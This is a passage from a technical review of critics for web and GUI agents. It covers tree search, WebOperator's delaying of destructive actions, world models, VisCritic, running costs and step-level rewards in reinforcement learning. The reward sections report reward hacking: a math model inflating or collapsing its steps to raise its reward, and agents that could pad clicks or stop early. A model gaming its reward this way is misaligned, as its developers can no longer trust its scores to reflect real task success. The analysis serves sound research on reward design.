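To return to an earlier page, Koh and colleagues' agent resets the whole site to its starting state and replays every action that led to the page. This works in WebArena because the researchers host the sites themselves, but an agent shopping on a real site can't reset the shop's database.

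Kim and colleagues use this constraint and their example of the eight plane tickets to argue that tree search on the web should not use critics that score whole attempts.

The argument doesn't apply in a sandbox. On a self-hosted copy of a site, a research team can make eight attempts, resetting the site between them, and have a judge model pick the best. But the user wants a ticket from the real airline, which offers no such copy. Even if it did, the agent would have to repeat the winning attempt on the real site, where the seat may be gone or the price may have changed.

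The argument also doesn't apply to tasks that only read. An agent can look up the cheapest four-star backpack eight times without harming anyone, and a judge can then choose among the eight answers. The extra attempts only take money and time. For tasks that end in a purchase, the agent could stop each attempt just before the last click and compare the results. This fails when earlier steps also change something, as when all eight attempts fill the same cart. Kim and colleagues are therefore right about bookings, payments and sent messages, but their conclusion is too broad.

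Irreversible actions are a bigger problem for tree search than for reranking, because a reranking agent executes one action per step, while a search also executes actions on branches it later abandons. If an abandoned branch posted a comment, the comment remains when the agent returns to a better branch.

### WebOperator: a queue of actions that the agent has not yet executed

*WebOperator* has its critic score actions before the agent executes them, so its queue can instead hold candidate actions, each with the page it belongs to. The agent can leave an action such as "Place order" in the queue while it explores elsewhere.

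At each new page, GPT-4o proposes up to three actions from three prompts. The prompts differ in how much history they include, how they phrase the task and whether they add examples from a database of earlier attempts on the WebArena sites. Simple checks reject actions that would fail, such as clicking a disabled button, and GPT-4o tries again. GPT-4o also writes the checklist and scores each action against it with Web-Shepherd's formula.

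When two proposals amount to the same action, the agent adds their scores. For example, two equivalent actions that score 0.4 each become one action with a score of 0.8, which beats a different action with 0.5. An action that the critic rates lower can therefore win because more prompts led to it.

#### Delaying risky actions

The agent sorts valid actions into three kinds. Safe actions, such as scrolling or following a link, change only what the browser shows. Destructive actions, such as submitting a form or deleting an item, change data the site keeps. Terminating actions end the task. The agent generally executes safe actions first. It ends the task only after the policy has proposed ending it a set number of times. Once it has executed a set number of destructive actions, it prefers ending the task to executing another.

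Before acting, the agent treats clicking a button or pressing Enter in a field as potentially destructive, unless the button has a label such as "back" or "search". After the action, it checks the network traffic, because GET requests normally only fetch data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change it. If the traffic shows a change, the agent discards all earlier pages and the queue, and makes the current page the new root of the search tree. The traffic check confirmed only about 37% of the flagged actions as destructive, so the agent often delays harmless clicks.

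The traffic check detects changes to data, whether or not they can be undone. Adding a backpack to the cart usually sends a POST request, so the agent loses its whole search tree, even though the user can remove the backpack with one click. The rules also delay a wrong purchase until the agent has explored more, but they don't prevent it, and the agent can't undo it afterwards.

#### Going back in a second tab

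To return to an earlier page, WebOperator opens a parallel tab, jumps to the nearest checkpoint and replays only the remaining actions, rather than everything from the start. It marks a page as a checkpoint if the page has a different URL from the one before it and looks the same after a refresh. Before each replayed action, the agent compares the target element and its surroundings in the accessibility tree with what it recorded on the first visit. If they differ, it closes the tab and picks another action from the queue. If everything matches, the new tab replaces the old one.

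Replaying actions in a second tab leaves the page in the first tab unchanged, but both tabs use the same account on the same server. Replaying a click that changed data would change it again, so the method still depends on detecting destructive actions correctly. On sites whose content changes constantly, the comparison may fail every time, reducing the search to an ordinary step-by-step run.

#### Results

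With GPT-4o as the policy, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 WebArena tasks. Among the other tree-search systems that used GPT-4o, WebPilot reached 37.2%, Branch-and-Browse 35.8%, and Koh and colleagues' system 19.2%. Only part of these differences can come from the search itself. The figures for the other systems come from their own papers, and Koh and colleagues used an earlier version of GPT-4o. ScribeAgent reached 53.0% with GPT-4o without tree search, and the 1.6-point difference between it and WebOperator is well within sampling error on 812 tasks.

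The ablation is better evidence about search because every version uses the same software and model. It covers 155 WebArena-lite tasks, and each row adds one component to the row above. The task counts are converted from the reported percentages.

| Component added | Tasks completed | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent, one action per step | 74 | 9.3 |
| Only action types that are possible on the page | 76 | 9.2 |
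| Checks that reject failing actions | 83 | 8.7 |
| Several candidates per step | 82 | 24.1 |
| Merging of equivalent candidates | 84 | 25.4 |
| A different prompt for each candidate | 85 | 25.3 |
| Plain tree search | 80 | 24.8 |
| Handling of destructive actions, and checkpoints | 80 | 27.1 |
| Rules for choosing by type of action | 91 | 29.7 |
| Backtracking in a second tab | 93 | 31.3 |

Of the 19 additional tasks, nine come from improvements to an agent that proposes a single action. Reranking, which chooses among several candidates without going back, adds two. Plain tree search then loses five, but the rest of the system turns this loss into a net gain of eight over reranking. The 95% interval for that gain is roughly −6 to 16 points, so the ablation doesn't establish that search with all its safeguards beats the same agent without search.

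The largest single improvement, 11 tasks, came from hand-written rules about when to execute each type of action. No version in the ablation replaces the critic or scrambles its scores, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on an accurate critic.

The agent backtracked at least once in about 40% of the tasks that it completed, and five times or more in fewer than 3%. It might have completed some of those tasks without backtracking. On 129 WebVoyager tasks, which use real websites, WebOperator completed 82 and AgentOccam, an agent without tree search, completed 63, though the two differ in much more than search.

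### Predicting the page before the click

Scoring an action before executing it is safer, but the critic must predict the result. Web-Shepherd failed to do this when it gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information. One remedy is a world model, a second model that predicts the page an action would lead to, so that the critic can compare predicted outcomes without executing any actions.

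Most world models for the web are trained to generate the next page or a summary of it. A click usually leaves most of the page unchanged, and a summary can omit the one thing that changed. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) instead trains an 8-billion-parameter model to describe an action's outcome well enough for a judge model to identify the resulting page. The judge is given the description and two real pages, one that resulted from the action and one that resulted from a different action at the same point. The world model gets its main reward when the judge matches the description to the right page. The judge isn't given the task, the starting page or the action, so the description has to contain whatever distinguishes the two outcomes.

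This required pages on which agents had taken different actions. The team found 7,730 by merging existing recordings of attempts that had passed through the same page.

On held-out examples, the judge picked the right page 80.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 74.5% with descriptions from WebDreamer and 70.2% with descriptions from WebWorld, two earlier world models. With descriptions from a prompted GPT-4o, it was 49.4%, about the same as guessing. The judge did no better (47.8%) with a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data to write out the next page's accessibility tree.

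The team then tested whether the descriptions help a critic choose actions. Each step in WebPRMBench has one preferred action and four rejected ones. The figures show how often the critic ranked the preferred action first, averaged over the benchmark's four task sources.

| Critic | Action only | With WebWorld's predictions | With the new model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 26.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% |
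| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 42.8% | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on Web-Shepherd's data | 55.8% | 67.6% | 72.7% |

Predictions from either world model helped all three critics. The team took the action-only figures from the paper on WebArbiter, a competing critic, and did not rerun them, so small differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. WebArbiter scored 74.6% without any predicted pages, slightly above the best result in the table.

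Results on the same benchmark give reason to doubt that Web-Shepherd generalises well. Its 8-billion-parameter version ranked the preferred action first on 43.9% of the benchmark's WebArena steps, compared with about 95% on Kim and colleagues' own WebArena steps. WebArbiter's developers ran this test and were promoting a competing critic, but the gap is very large.

The team also ran live tasks on WebArena-lite, with GPT-4o both proposing the actions and choosing among them:

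- 13.94% (23 of 165 tasks) when GPT-4o proposed one action per step
- 21.82% (36 tasks) when it chose among five candidates
- 28.48% (47 tasks) when it also saw the predicted outcome of each candidate

With the predictions added, the agent solved 11 more tasks, with a 95% interval of about −3 to 16 points. The improvement over the plain agent is clear, but a single comparison of this size is not enough to tell how much of it is due to the world model. The agent never backtracks in this set-up, so the method is reranking with one-step lookahead.

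Success rates are informative only when compared within one study. A plain GPT-4o agent that proposes one action per step completed 13.9% of WebArena-lite in this study, 31.5% in Kim and colleagues' test and 47.7% in WebOperator's slightly smaller version of the benchmark. The differences come from prompts, page formats and the software around the model, and they are larger than the gain any of these studies measured from adding a critic.

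### Checking the page after the click

*VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) does its main check after an action is executed, when a critic compares the screenshots from before and after it. An image encoder turns each screenshot into a grid of feature vectors, and subtracting one grid from the other shows where the screen changed and by how much. From these differences, the action and the task, the critic estimates the probability that the action worked, the progress made and the type of error, such as "no effect" or "wrong target". If the probability falls below 0.5, the agent can retry or go back.

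Qian trained the critic on about 202,000 examples without collecting new human labels. Steps from successful attempts served as correct examples. To make incorrect examples, Qian replaced the action or the second screenshot, paired nearly identical screens, or took steps from failed attempts after they had gone wrong. More than three quarters of the examples come from phone recordings, and none come from WebArena.

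On WebArena, VisCritic raised the success rates of four agents by 3.3 to 6.6 points. The strongest agent, built on Qwen2.5-VL, went from 22.8% to 29.4% with VisCritic and to 26.5% with the best text-based critic. The comparison with other critics is better evidence of VisCritic's value than the gain over the plain agent, because Qian used the same retry procedure for every critic but did not measure the effect of retrying alone. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, a text-based critic slightly outperformed VisCritic with the same agent (17.4% against 17.1%).

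VisCritic can also check actions before execution, if another model predicts the screen that each candidate action would produce. Qian recommends checking after execution because it uses real screenshots. An ablation on phone tasks supports this. The agent scored 19.8% without a critic, 24.8% with the full system, and 21.4% when only the check after execution was removed. But the test had only 34 tasks, so these differences amount to one or two tasks per run.

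A check after execution helps only when the agent can still repair the damage. In Qian's example, the agent clicks "Share" instead of "Order" and can fix the mistake by closing a pop-up. If it clicked "Order" instead of "Share", the check would detect the error only after the shop had received the order. Qian also lists small text changes as a weakness, such as a counter going from 3 to 4. On a shopping page, such a change is often the only sign that an item has reached the cart.

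### The running cost

Kim and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running tree search with GPT-4o on WebArena's 812 tasks costs about $14,000, or about $17 per task. They also estimated that inference takes 40 hours, or about three minutes per task, on a single A100, a data-centre graphics card. Their own experiment cost much less because, although they call it tree search, it reranks five candidates and never backtracks.

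Most of the expense comes from processing input. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, each scored instance averaged 81,287 input tokens (words or parts of words) and only 1,953 output tokens. If the critic receives the history of the attempt, its input grows with every step.

The number of calls depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Proposals from the policy | Critic's work | Actions on the site |
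|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | up to 380 per search | up to 20 pages scored per search | a reset and replay for each return |
| WebOperator | about 31 per task | at least one call per distinct candidate, plus a checklist | up to 20 steps per task, plus replays |
| *Discriminative World Models* | 5 per step | 5 predicted outcomes and a ranking per step | one per step |
| VisCritic, after execution | 1 per step | one pass of 66 milliseconds per step | one per step, plus retries |

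The figure is 380 if the critic scores 20 pages and the policy produces 20 samples on each page except the last. It is usually smaller because of the depth limit.

Waiting for pages also adds to the search time. Qian puts a typical interaction at 1 to 3 seconds, so returning to a page four clicks deep by replay takes 4 to 12 seconds on top of the reset. WebOperator uses checkpoints largely to cut this time.

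WebOperator completed more WebArena tasks when it was allowed more steps, with success rising from 24.4% at a limit of 5 steps to 42.7% at 10, 48.4% at 15 and 54.6% at 20. But the limit counts every step on the site, including those an agent without search would need. A task that takes eight steps is impossible with a limit of five, however good the critic is, so some of the increase comes from having enough steps to finish.

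## Using step scores as reward in reinforcement learning

Unlike agents that use reranking or tree search, an agent trained on step scores can work without the critic once training is finished, generating only one proposal per step. During training, a formula turns the score for an action, such as a click, into an update of the policy's weights. The formulas in use differ in how precisely they identify the action that went wrong.

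### From a score to an update

For each action in an attempt, PPO and GRPO calculate an advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and the effect is larger the further the advantage is from zero. The critic can influence training only through the advantage.

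#### A reward at every step

In PPO, the critic's score can serve as the reward r at each step, with the outcome reward added at the last one. PPO's second network estimates V(s), the total reward still to come from page s. From these the algorithm calculates

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Here δ is the reward for a step plus the predicted future reward from the new page, minus the future reward the network predicted before the step. The advantage of an action is its own δ plus the δs of later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step, where γ discounts later rewards and λ sets how far back credit goes.

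Suppose the agent in the backpack task opens the wrong product at step eight, and the predicted reward drops. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, training penalizes the wrong click by the full drop, the click before it by 95% of the drop, and the filter click at step three by 77%, even though that click was correct. GUI-Shepherd, a critic trained on human labels, has served as a reward for PPO in this way. The method works only as well as the second network learns to predict success from screenshots.

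#### The mean step score

SeekJudge, the critic of Wan and colleagues, returns a score for the whole attempt and one for each step. In its default form, GRPO uses

R = trajectory score + w × (mean of the attempt's step scores)

A = (R − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

where the group consists of eight attempts at the same task and w is 2. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. The step scores can make one attempt rank above another, for example a tidy failure above a messy one, but the policy gets no information about which click to change.

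#### A separate advantage for each step

Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *StainFlow*, a study of phone agents, keep the advantage from the outcome reward and add a second term for the step:

A_t = (R − μ_R)/σ_R + η × (r_t − μ_P)/σ_P

The mean μ_R and standard deviation σ_R are computed from the outcome rewards of the attempts in the group, and μ_P and σ_P from the pooled step scores of all those attempts. Shang and colleagues adopted the same formula, and both teams set the weight η to 0.5.

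Suppose a group contains two four-step attempts at the backpack task. The first ends with the right backpack in the cart but includes a useless click. The second makes three good steps and then adds the wrong product. The critic scores each good step 1 and each bad step 0.

| Action | Critic's score | Advantage with the mean step score | Separate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good step, successful attempt | 1 | +1.00 | +1.29 |
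| Useless click, successful attempt | 0 | +1.00 | +0.13 |
| Good step, failed attempt | 1 | −1.00 | −0.71 |
| Wrong product, failed attempt | 0 | −1.00 | −1.87 |

Both attempts have a mean step score of 0.75, so the mean doesn't distinguish them and only the outcome does. With separate advantages, choosing the wrong product gets the strongest correction, but training still slightly encourages the useless click and discourages the good steps of the failed attempt. Here the useless click's advantage would turn negative once η exceeded 0.58, and the good steps' advantages would turn positive only above 1.73. More weight on the step scores is not always better, though. Hao and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and 0.5 gave the highest success rate.

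*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter version to mathematics problems, training a 7-billion-parameter model with a critic that judges each line of reasoning. One of its formulas sets the advantage to zero wherever the critic's verdict on a step disagrees with the outcome. In the table above, the good steps of the successful attempt would keep +1, the wrong product would keep −1, and the other two rows would become zero. The model trained this way averaged 44.0% accuracy on three tests, compared with 41.1% when the same critic judged only the whole solution.

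#### Several candidates for the same step

The last formula does not compare attempts. The policy proposes several actions for one page, the critic scores each of them, and GRPO compares the scores with one another:

A_k = (r_k − mean of the candidates' scores) / (standard deviation of the candidates' scores)

This set-up is the same as in reranking, except that the scores change the policy and the browser executes none of the candidates. Because all the candidates start from the same page, any difference between their scores must come from the actions. With eight candidates and yes-or-no scores, a single approved action gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. If the critic approves four, those four get +1 and the others get −1. If it approves all or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that page.

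Training concentrates on pages where the policy is usually wrong, which is useful if the critic is right. But if the critic mistakenly approves one action on such a page and rejects the rest, training reinforces that action most strongly.

### When the reward pays for extra steps

If each step the critic approves earns one point, an agent that reaches the right backpack in six approved steps earns 6 points, while one that takes twelve earns 12. The longer route might sort the results by price, then by rating, then by price again, and each click looks reasonable on its own.

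A bonus for finishing doesn't solve the problem unless it is large. With a bonus of 5, the short route earns 11 and the long route earns 17, but a twelve-step attempt that never buys anything earns 12, more than the short route. Discounting doesn't solve it either. At γ = 0.95, the approved steps are worth 5.3 points on the short route and 9.2 on the long one.

Averaging the step scores removes the reward for length when the critic approves every step, because a 6-step route and a 12-step route then both average 1. But if each route contains one wrong step, scored 0, the short route averages 5/6 (0.83) and the long one 11/12 (0.92), so adding easy steps to an attempt that contains a mistake still raises its reward.

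#### Step inflation in mathematics

Rahman and colleagues observed exactly this. One of their rewards was

r = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270, where it spread basic additions over several lines. The reward kept rising during training, but this formula gave the lowest test accuracy of the four compared.

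GRPO amplifies even a small incentive to write longer solutions. With one wrong step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, so if two solutions get the same verdict and differ only by that 0.01, the longer one gets an advantage of +1 and the shorter one −1. Once the policy solves a problem reliably, the step term is the only part of the reward that still differs between solutions.

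The formula that zeroes mismatched advantages also produced longer and longer solutions without a penalty on the number of steps. As solutions grew, the critic found fewer of their wrong steps, which left few mismatches to remove.

#### Collapse to a single step

Another formula had the opposite effect on the model. In a solution with K steps, each correct step scores +1/K and each wrong step scores −1/K. The formula standardises these scores over all the steps in the group, then adds up the standardised scores from each step to the end. The raw scores of a fully correct solution add up to 1 at any length, so the formula seems not to favour short or long solutions.

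The standardisation breaks this neutrality. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one written as a single step and the other as four. The scores are 1 and four times 0.25, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The single step gets (1 − 0.4)/0.3 = +2. Each of the four steps gets −0.5, so the first step, which is credited with the sum of all four, gets −2. Subtracting the group's mean once per step therefore penalises solutions with more steps. The model in the experiment learned to put its whole solution inside one step marker, and the critic usually marked it correct.

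#### What carries over to a browser

In mathematics, a model can easily merge or split steps because it decides where each one begins and ends. A web agent cannot merge six clicks into one, since the page has to load in between. Inflation carries over more directly, because an agent can scroll down and up again, reopen a product or set a filter twice. The Web-Shepherd paper lists a preference for repeating earlier actions among the critic's mistakes. On the web, the equivalent of collapse is stopping early, because an agent that makes one approved click and quits has a perfect step average.

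Training runs limit inflation by capping the length of attempts, as Wan and colleagues did at 15 steps. Whether inflation appears depends on the reward formula. Hao and colleagues' phone agent averaged 18.4 steps per task after training with StainFlow's step rewards, compared with 21.0 after training on the outcome reward alone and 21.7 before training. Their formula compares each step with the average step in the group, so a redundant step gets a lower advantage instead of adding another point.

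### Potential-based shaping

There is a classical way to reward intermediate progress without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and add this reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra reward at each step is the discounted change in potential, γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t). Over an attempt of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential of a finished attempt is zero, every attempt that starts from s_0 gets the same total extra reward, −Φ(s_0), whatever its length and route. The extra reward therefore doesn't change which policies are optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the optimal policy in some environments.

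In the backpack task, Φ could be the completed share of the checklist. If the agent clears a filter it needs, Φ falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and the agent loses 0.25 in reward. It regains the 0.25 when it sets the filter again. With γ = 1, the detour adds no net reward, so the twelve-step route has no advantage over the six-step route.

The guarantee covers the optimal policy, not the speed of learning or the policy that a short training run ends up with. In PPO, if the second network has learned the values exactly, its estimate with shaping is V(s) − Φ(s), and every surprise δ is the same as without shaping. Shaping can therefore help only while that network is still inaccurate. In GRPO, if the algorithm adds up the shaping rewards of each attempt, the total is the same for every attempt at a task. Subtracting the group's mean removes it, so a reward that fully meets the conditions has no effect.

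A critic that judges actions does not meet the conditions by default. It scores an action on a page, whereas the theorem requires a difference between the potentials of two pages. If the critic approves both setting a filter and clearing it, an agent can repeat the two actions and collect two points each time. This cannot happen with a reward based on potentials, because the changes in potential around a closed loop add up to zero.

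Critics that use hindsight are further from meeting the theorem's conditions. Shang and colleagues use later screenshots to score a click, so two identical clicks on identical pages can earn different rewards depending on what followed. The theorem also doesn't cover computing a separate advantage for each step, even if the step score is a change in potential. Each advantage includes only one change, so a necessary step back counts against the agent without the later gain that would cancel it.

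A developer could build a potential for reward shaping from a critic like Web-Shepherd, whose checklist score carries completed items forward. The critic would have to score the page the agent reached, not the proposed click, and the reward would have to be the change in that score. The potential would also have to be set to zero at the end of the attempt. Otherwise, the agent would keep a bonus equal to the critic's score for the final page, which would reward it for stopping on pages that the critic scores too high.

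The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes the ideal reward as a signal for finishing the task plus a dense function of the state, the action and the goal. It warns that overly dense signals cause reward hacking. Because the dense function depends on the action, the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell applies only if the function has the form of a change in potential.

### SeekJudge: the mean compared with separate step rewards

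Wan and colleagues tested two ways of using step scores from one critic, SeekJudge, and kept the rest of the training unchanged. They designed SeekJudge to address a weakness of judges that read all the screenshots at once. When they gave a judge more screenshots of the same attempt, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 68 to 61, even though the input always included the decisive screenshot.

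SeekJudge therefore never looks at more than two screenshots at a time. One model with 9 billion parameters plays four roles. The first describes what changed between two consecutive screenshots, and the second names the element that each click hit. Their outputs form a text timeline of the attempt. The third reads the timeline and, if it needs more evidence, picks a screenshot and sends a question about it to the fourth, for up to eight rounds. The third role then rates the attempt on seven scales, such as how much of the goal the agent completed, and assigns each step to one of nine classes.

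Each class has a fixed score:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Completes a subgoal | +0.15 |
| Picks the right option where the choice needs knowledge of the application | +0.10 |
| Reverses an earlier mistake | +0.05 |
| Ordinary step on the right path | 0 |
| Detour, ignored warning or pointless repetition | −0.05 |
| Harmful action, or a false claim to have finished | −0.15 |

Wan and colleagues average the step scores because a sum would give longer attempts more reward. Ordinary steps score zero, so padding an attempt with them moves its average towards zero. An attempt that completes two subgoals in six steps, four of them ordinary, gets 2 × 0.30/6 = 0.10 from the step term. With ten ordinary steps it gets only 0.05. The same padding would halve a bad attempt's penalty. SeekJudge labels detours and repetitions separately, which limits this benefit as long as it recognises them.

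#### Adding the mean

For the ablation, Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a computer-use model, on LibreOffice Impress tasks from OSWorld. They used OSWorld's own rules to judge success on the test tasks. For each reward, they ran three passes over 23 test tasks at each of five points during training, for a total of 345 attempts.

| Training reward | Test success | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
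| OSWorld's rules, yes or no | 30.43% | 105 |
| SeekJudge's verdict, yes or no | 35.94% | 124 |
| SeekJudge's trajectory score, continuous | 33.62% | 116 |
| Continuous score plus mean step score | 38.84% | 134 |

Adding the mean step score raised success by 5.2 points over the continuous score. Repeated runs of the same set-up had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8, and the gain is just under two standard errors. The gain over SeekJudge's plain verdict is only 2.9 points, about one standard error. The mean step score probably helps, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model on one application.

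#### Giving each step its own reward

In the second variant, each step earns the attempt's reward R plus twice its own step score, and GRPO standardises over all the steps in the group. The critic now tells good and bad clicks within an attempt apart. These are the changes in test success, in points, compared with the version that uses only the mean:

| Policy | Chrome | Impress | Operating system |
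|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

The changes run from −10.0 to +10.3 points, and four of the six are negative. They average −1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. Both large changes come from the operating-system tasks. The test set has only twelve of these, so one task that the agent always solves under one reward and never under the other changes the result by 8.3 points. Wan and colleagues found no consistent gain and left per-step credit to future work.

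One possible reason is that the standardisation takes the group's mean over steps, so an attempt with fifteen steps counts three times as much as one with five. Another is the critic's errors. On Wan and colleagues' benchmark of hard cases, the trained SeekJudge found a third of the wrong steps, and more than half of the steps it flagged were fine. Averaging scores over a whole attempt smooths out some of these errors, but rewarding each step separately applies each error directly to the step where it occurs.

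Averaged over both policies and all three kinds of task, SeekJudge's default reward gave 3.3 points more test success (2.9 standard errors) than using OSWorld's rules as the reward, even though the rules also decided test success. This comparison is stronger than the ablation, but it concerns the entire reward, whose main part is the trajectory score. The reward was also not independent of the rules, because Wan and colleagues had fitted the model that combines the rating scales to the rules' verdicts on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policies. During training, the critic's pass rate rose faster than the rules' pass rate.

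Judging long attempts takes time, which leaves the graphics cards idle during reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues cut the overhead per round of interaction from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds by running part of the judging while the desktop was still executing actions.

### Step rewards on top of an outcome reward

The other 2026 studies that compare a step reward with an outcome reward alone all use phone or desktop agents. Only one includes browser work, through OSWorld's Chrome tasks.

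| Study | Test | Before training | Outcome reward alone | With step rewards | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Phone, AndroidWorld | 48.3% | 54.3% | 62.3% | AndroidWorld's rules |
| *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) | Phone, AndroidWorld and MobileMiniWob++ | | gain of 6.1 | gain of 9.2 | The benchmarks' task checks |
| Shang and colleagues | Desktop, three OSWorld applications | 22.6% | 30.4% | 34.5% | OSWorld's scripts |

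In all three studies, training on the outcome reward alone already helped, and step rewards added between three and eight points.

#### Phone agents

StainFlow scores a step by what the phone's screen shows. A helper model extracts from the instruction the details that a screenshot can confirm, such as a contact's name or a date. Each detail has a concentration between 0 and 1. If the detail is visible, its concentration equals the helper's confidence that it is there. Otherwise, the concentration decays from step to step. The helper also checks whether each step establishes a new fact that matters to the task. The step's score is 0.4 times the weighted average concentration, plus 0.6 if the step establishes such a fact.

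The check is necessary because concentration measures only where the agent is, so an agent can keep a high concentration by staying on a page that contains the right names. When Hao and colleagues rewarded concentration alone, the steps of failed attempts still earned 0.62 on average, and the trained agent's success rate was 56.0%. The full method reached 60.3% with the same helper model and 62.3% with a larger one.

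On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the full gain over the outcome reward is about nine tasks. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% interval of about −5 to 21 percentage points. The training tasks came from the same templates as the test tasks, with different random details, so the result is little evidence of performance on unfamiliar kinds of task.

Hao and colleagues also trained the same policy with step rewards from other teams' critics. GUI-Critic-R1, which judges each action as correct or incorrect, reached 56.0%, only two more tasks than with the outcome reward alone. OS-Themis, which checks milestones, reached 58.6% with the smaller helper model and 60.3% with the larger one.

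ADMIRE, the method in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, extracts milestones from successful attempts and gives credit differently in successful and failed ones. In its developers' tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, ADMIRE raised average success by 9.2%, compared with 6.1% for the outcome reward and 5.8% for a conventional step reward. Hao and colleagues found a similar gain over the outcome reward, about three points, with ADMIRE reaching success rates of 56.9% and 57.8%.

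#### Desktop agents

Shang and colleagues divide a finished attempt into groups of consecutive steps that share a subgoal, such as setting the filters. A model labels each step by how well the agent executed it and how useful it was, and a fixed table turns the two labels into a score from 0 to 1. The model scores each group the same way. A step's reward is its own score times its group's score, so a perfectly executed click earns little if the whole subgoal was a mistake. In the backpack task, putting the 3.8-star backpack in the cart would count as harmful and earn zero, even if the click was precise.

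Trained with these rewards, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded on 34.5% of tasks on average over three runs, compared with 30.4% for the outcome reward alone. On the Chrome tasks, the rates were 43.4% and 37.0%. The overall gain of 4.1 points is about six tasks, assuming a test set of 140, which fits the published rates. The single run that Shang and colleagues also report is misleading, because the outcome reward reached 35.7% in that run, about five points above its three-run average and higher than the new method's average.

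When the same study used SeekJudge's step scores in the formula with a separate advantage for each step, the result was 31.4%, one point higher than with the outcome reward. This agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that separate step rewards from SeekJudge give no consistent gain. Across these studies, critics that approve or reject individual steps added zero to two points. Rewards that track progress through the task produced the larger gains, although each study's best result came from the method it was introducing.

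#### Credit without a critic

Some of the benefit of step-level credit is available without a step critic. *ClawGUI* (2026), a framework for training agents on graphical interfaces, compares GRPO with GiGPO, a variant that finds steps where different attempts reached the same screen and compares how well those attempts went from there. If three attempts reach the same search page and only the one that sets a filter succeeds, the filter click gets the credit. On phone tasks from the MobileWorld benchmark, GiGPO raised success from 14.5% to 17.1% using only outcome rewards. ADMIRE's milestones added a similar amount, but on a different benchmark with a different policy. None of the three studies in the table includes this control, so part of the gain they attribute to their critics may come from finer credit alone.

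### Training on live websites

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on real websites and gave the critic a larger role. It repeats two stages ten times. In the first, the current policy attempts 256 tasks in a browser, and the system records every page it reaches. In the second, which doesn't use the browser, the policy proposes several new actions for each recorded page, a critic approves or rejects each one, and GRPO compares the candidates with one another.

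The critic gets the task, the history, the proposed action and a screenshot with the click's target marked. The method needs no outcome reward. It drops attempts that ran out of steps but keeps those that ended with a wrong answer, because the critic can recognize a good click even in a failed attempt.

The comparison includes two other ways of training on the agent's own attempts. One imitates the successful attempts. The other uses the same step-level GRPO but replaces the critic with a rule, which rewards a candidate only if it matches what the agent did at that point in a successful attempt. These are the success rates for the 4-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-5 as the judge:

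| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Step rewards from the rule | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| Step rewards from the critic | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

The critic beats the rule on WebVoyager by 7.7 points, and by 9.4 with an 8-billion-parameter policy. Most of this gain comes from training on more pages. When He and colleagues restricted the critic to pages the rule can use, the 4-billion-parameter policy reached 36.6% with a small critic and 36.8% with GPT-5-mini as the critic, about two points above the rule. The rest of the gain appeared when the critic could also use failed attempts. This is still a benefit of having a critic, since the rule has nothing to compare with on those pages, but it is weak evidence of whether the critic's judgments are more accurate.

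The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. On Online-Mind2Web, the smaller policy did slightly worse with the critic than with the rule, and the larger one did slightly better (28.2% against 26.2%). The success rates on Mind2Web-Live are all consistent with a set of 72 tasks, so the 6.9-point lead there amounts to five tasks. He and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning with the outcome reward alone, so the study cannot show what step rewards add to it. A language model judges success, which is a less independent check than the rules in AndroidWorld or OSWorld.

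*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar training, in which the algorithm compares several responses to the same step. The reward comes from a sequence of checks on the action's format, its parameters and whether the written reasoning fits the action. The first check that fails sets the reward, which can take three values. A correct click therefore doesn't earn full reward if the reasoning doesn't fit it.

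#### Does training tolerate a worse critic?

He and colleagues argue that a noisy critic does less harm in training than in best-of-N. In best-of-N, one wrong preference makes the agent take the wrong action, whereas each training update combines scores from many pages and candidates, so a single mistake has little effect. As evidence, they cite the restricted comparison, in which GPT-5-mini approved about half of the candidates and the small critic more than 70%, yet the policies trained with them were almost equally good.

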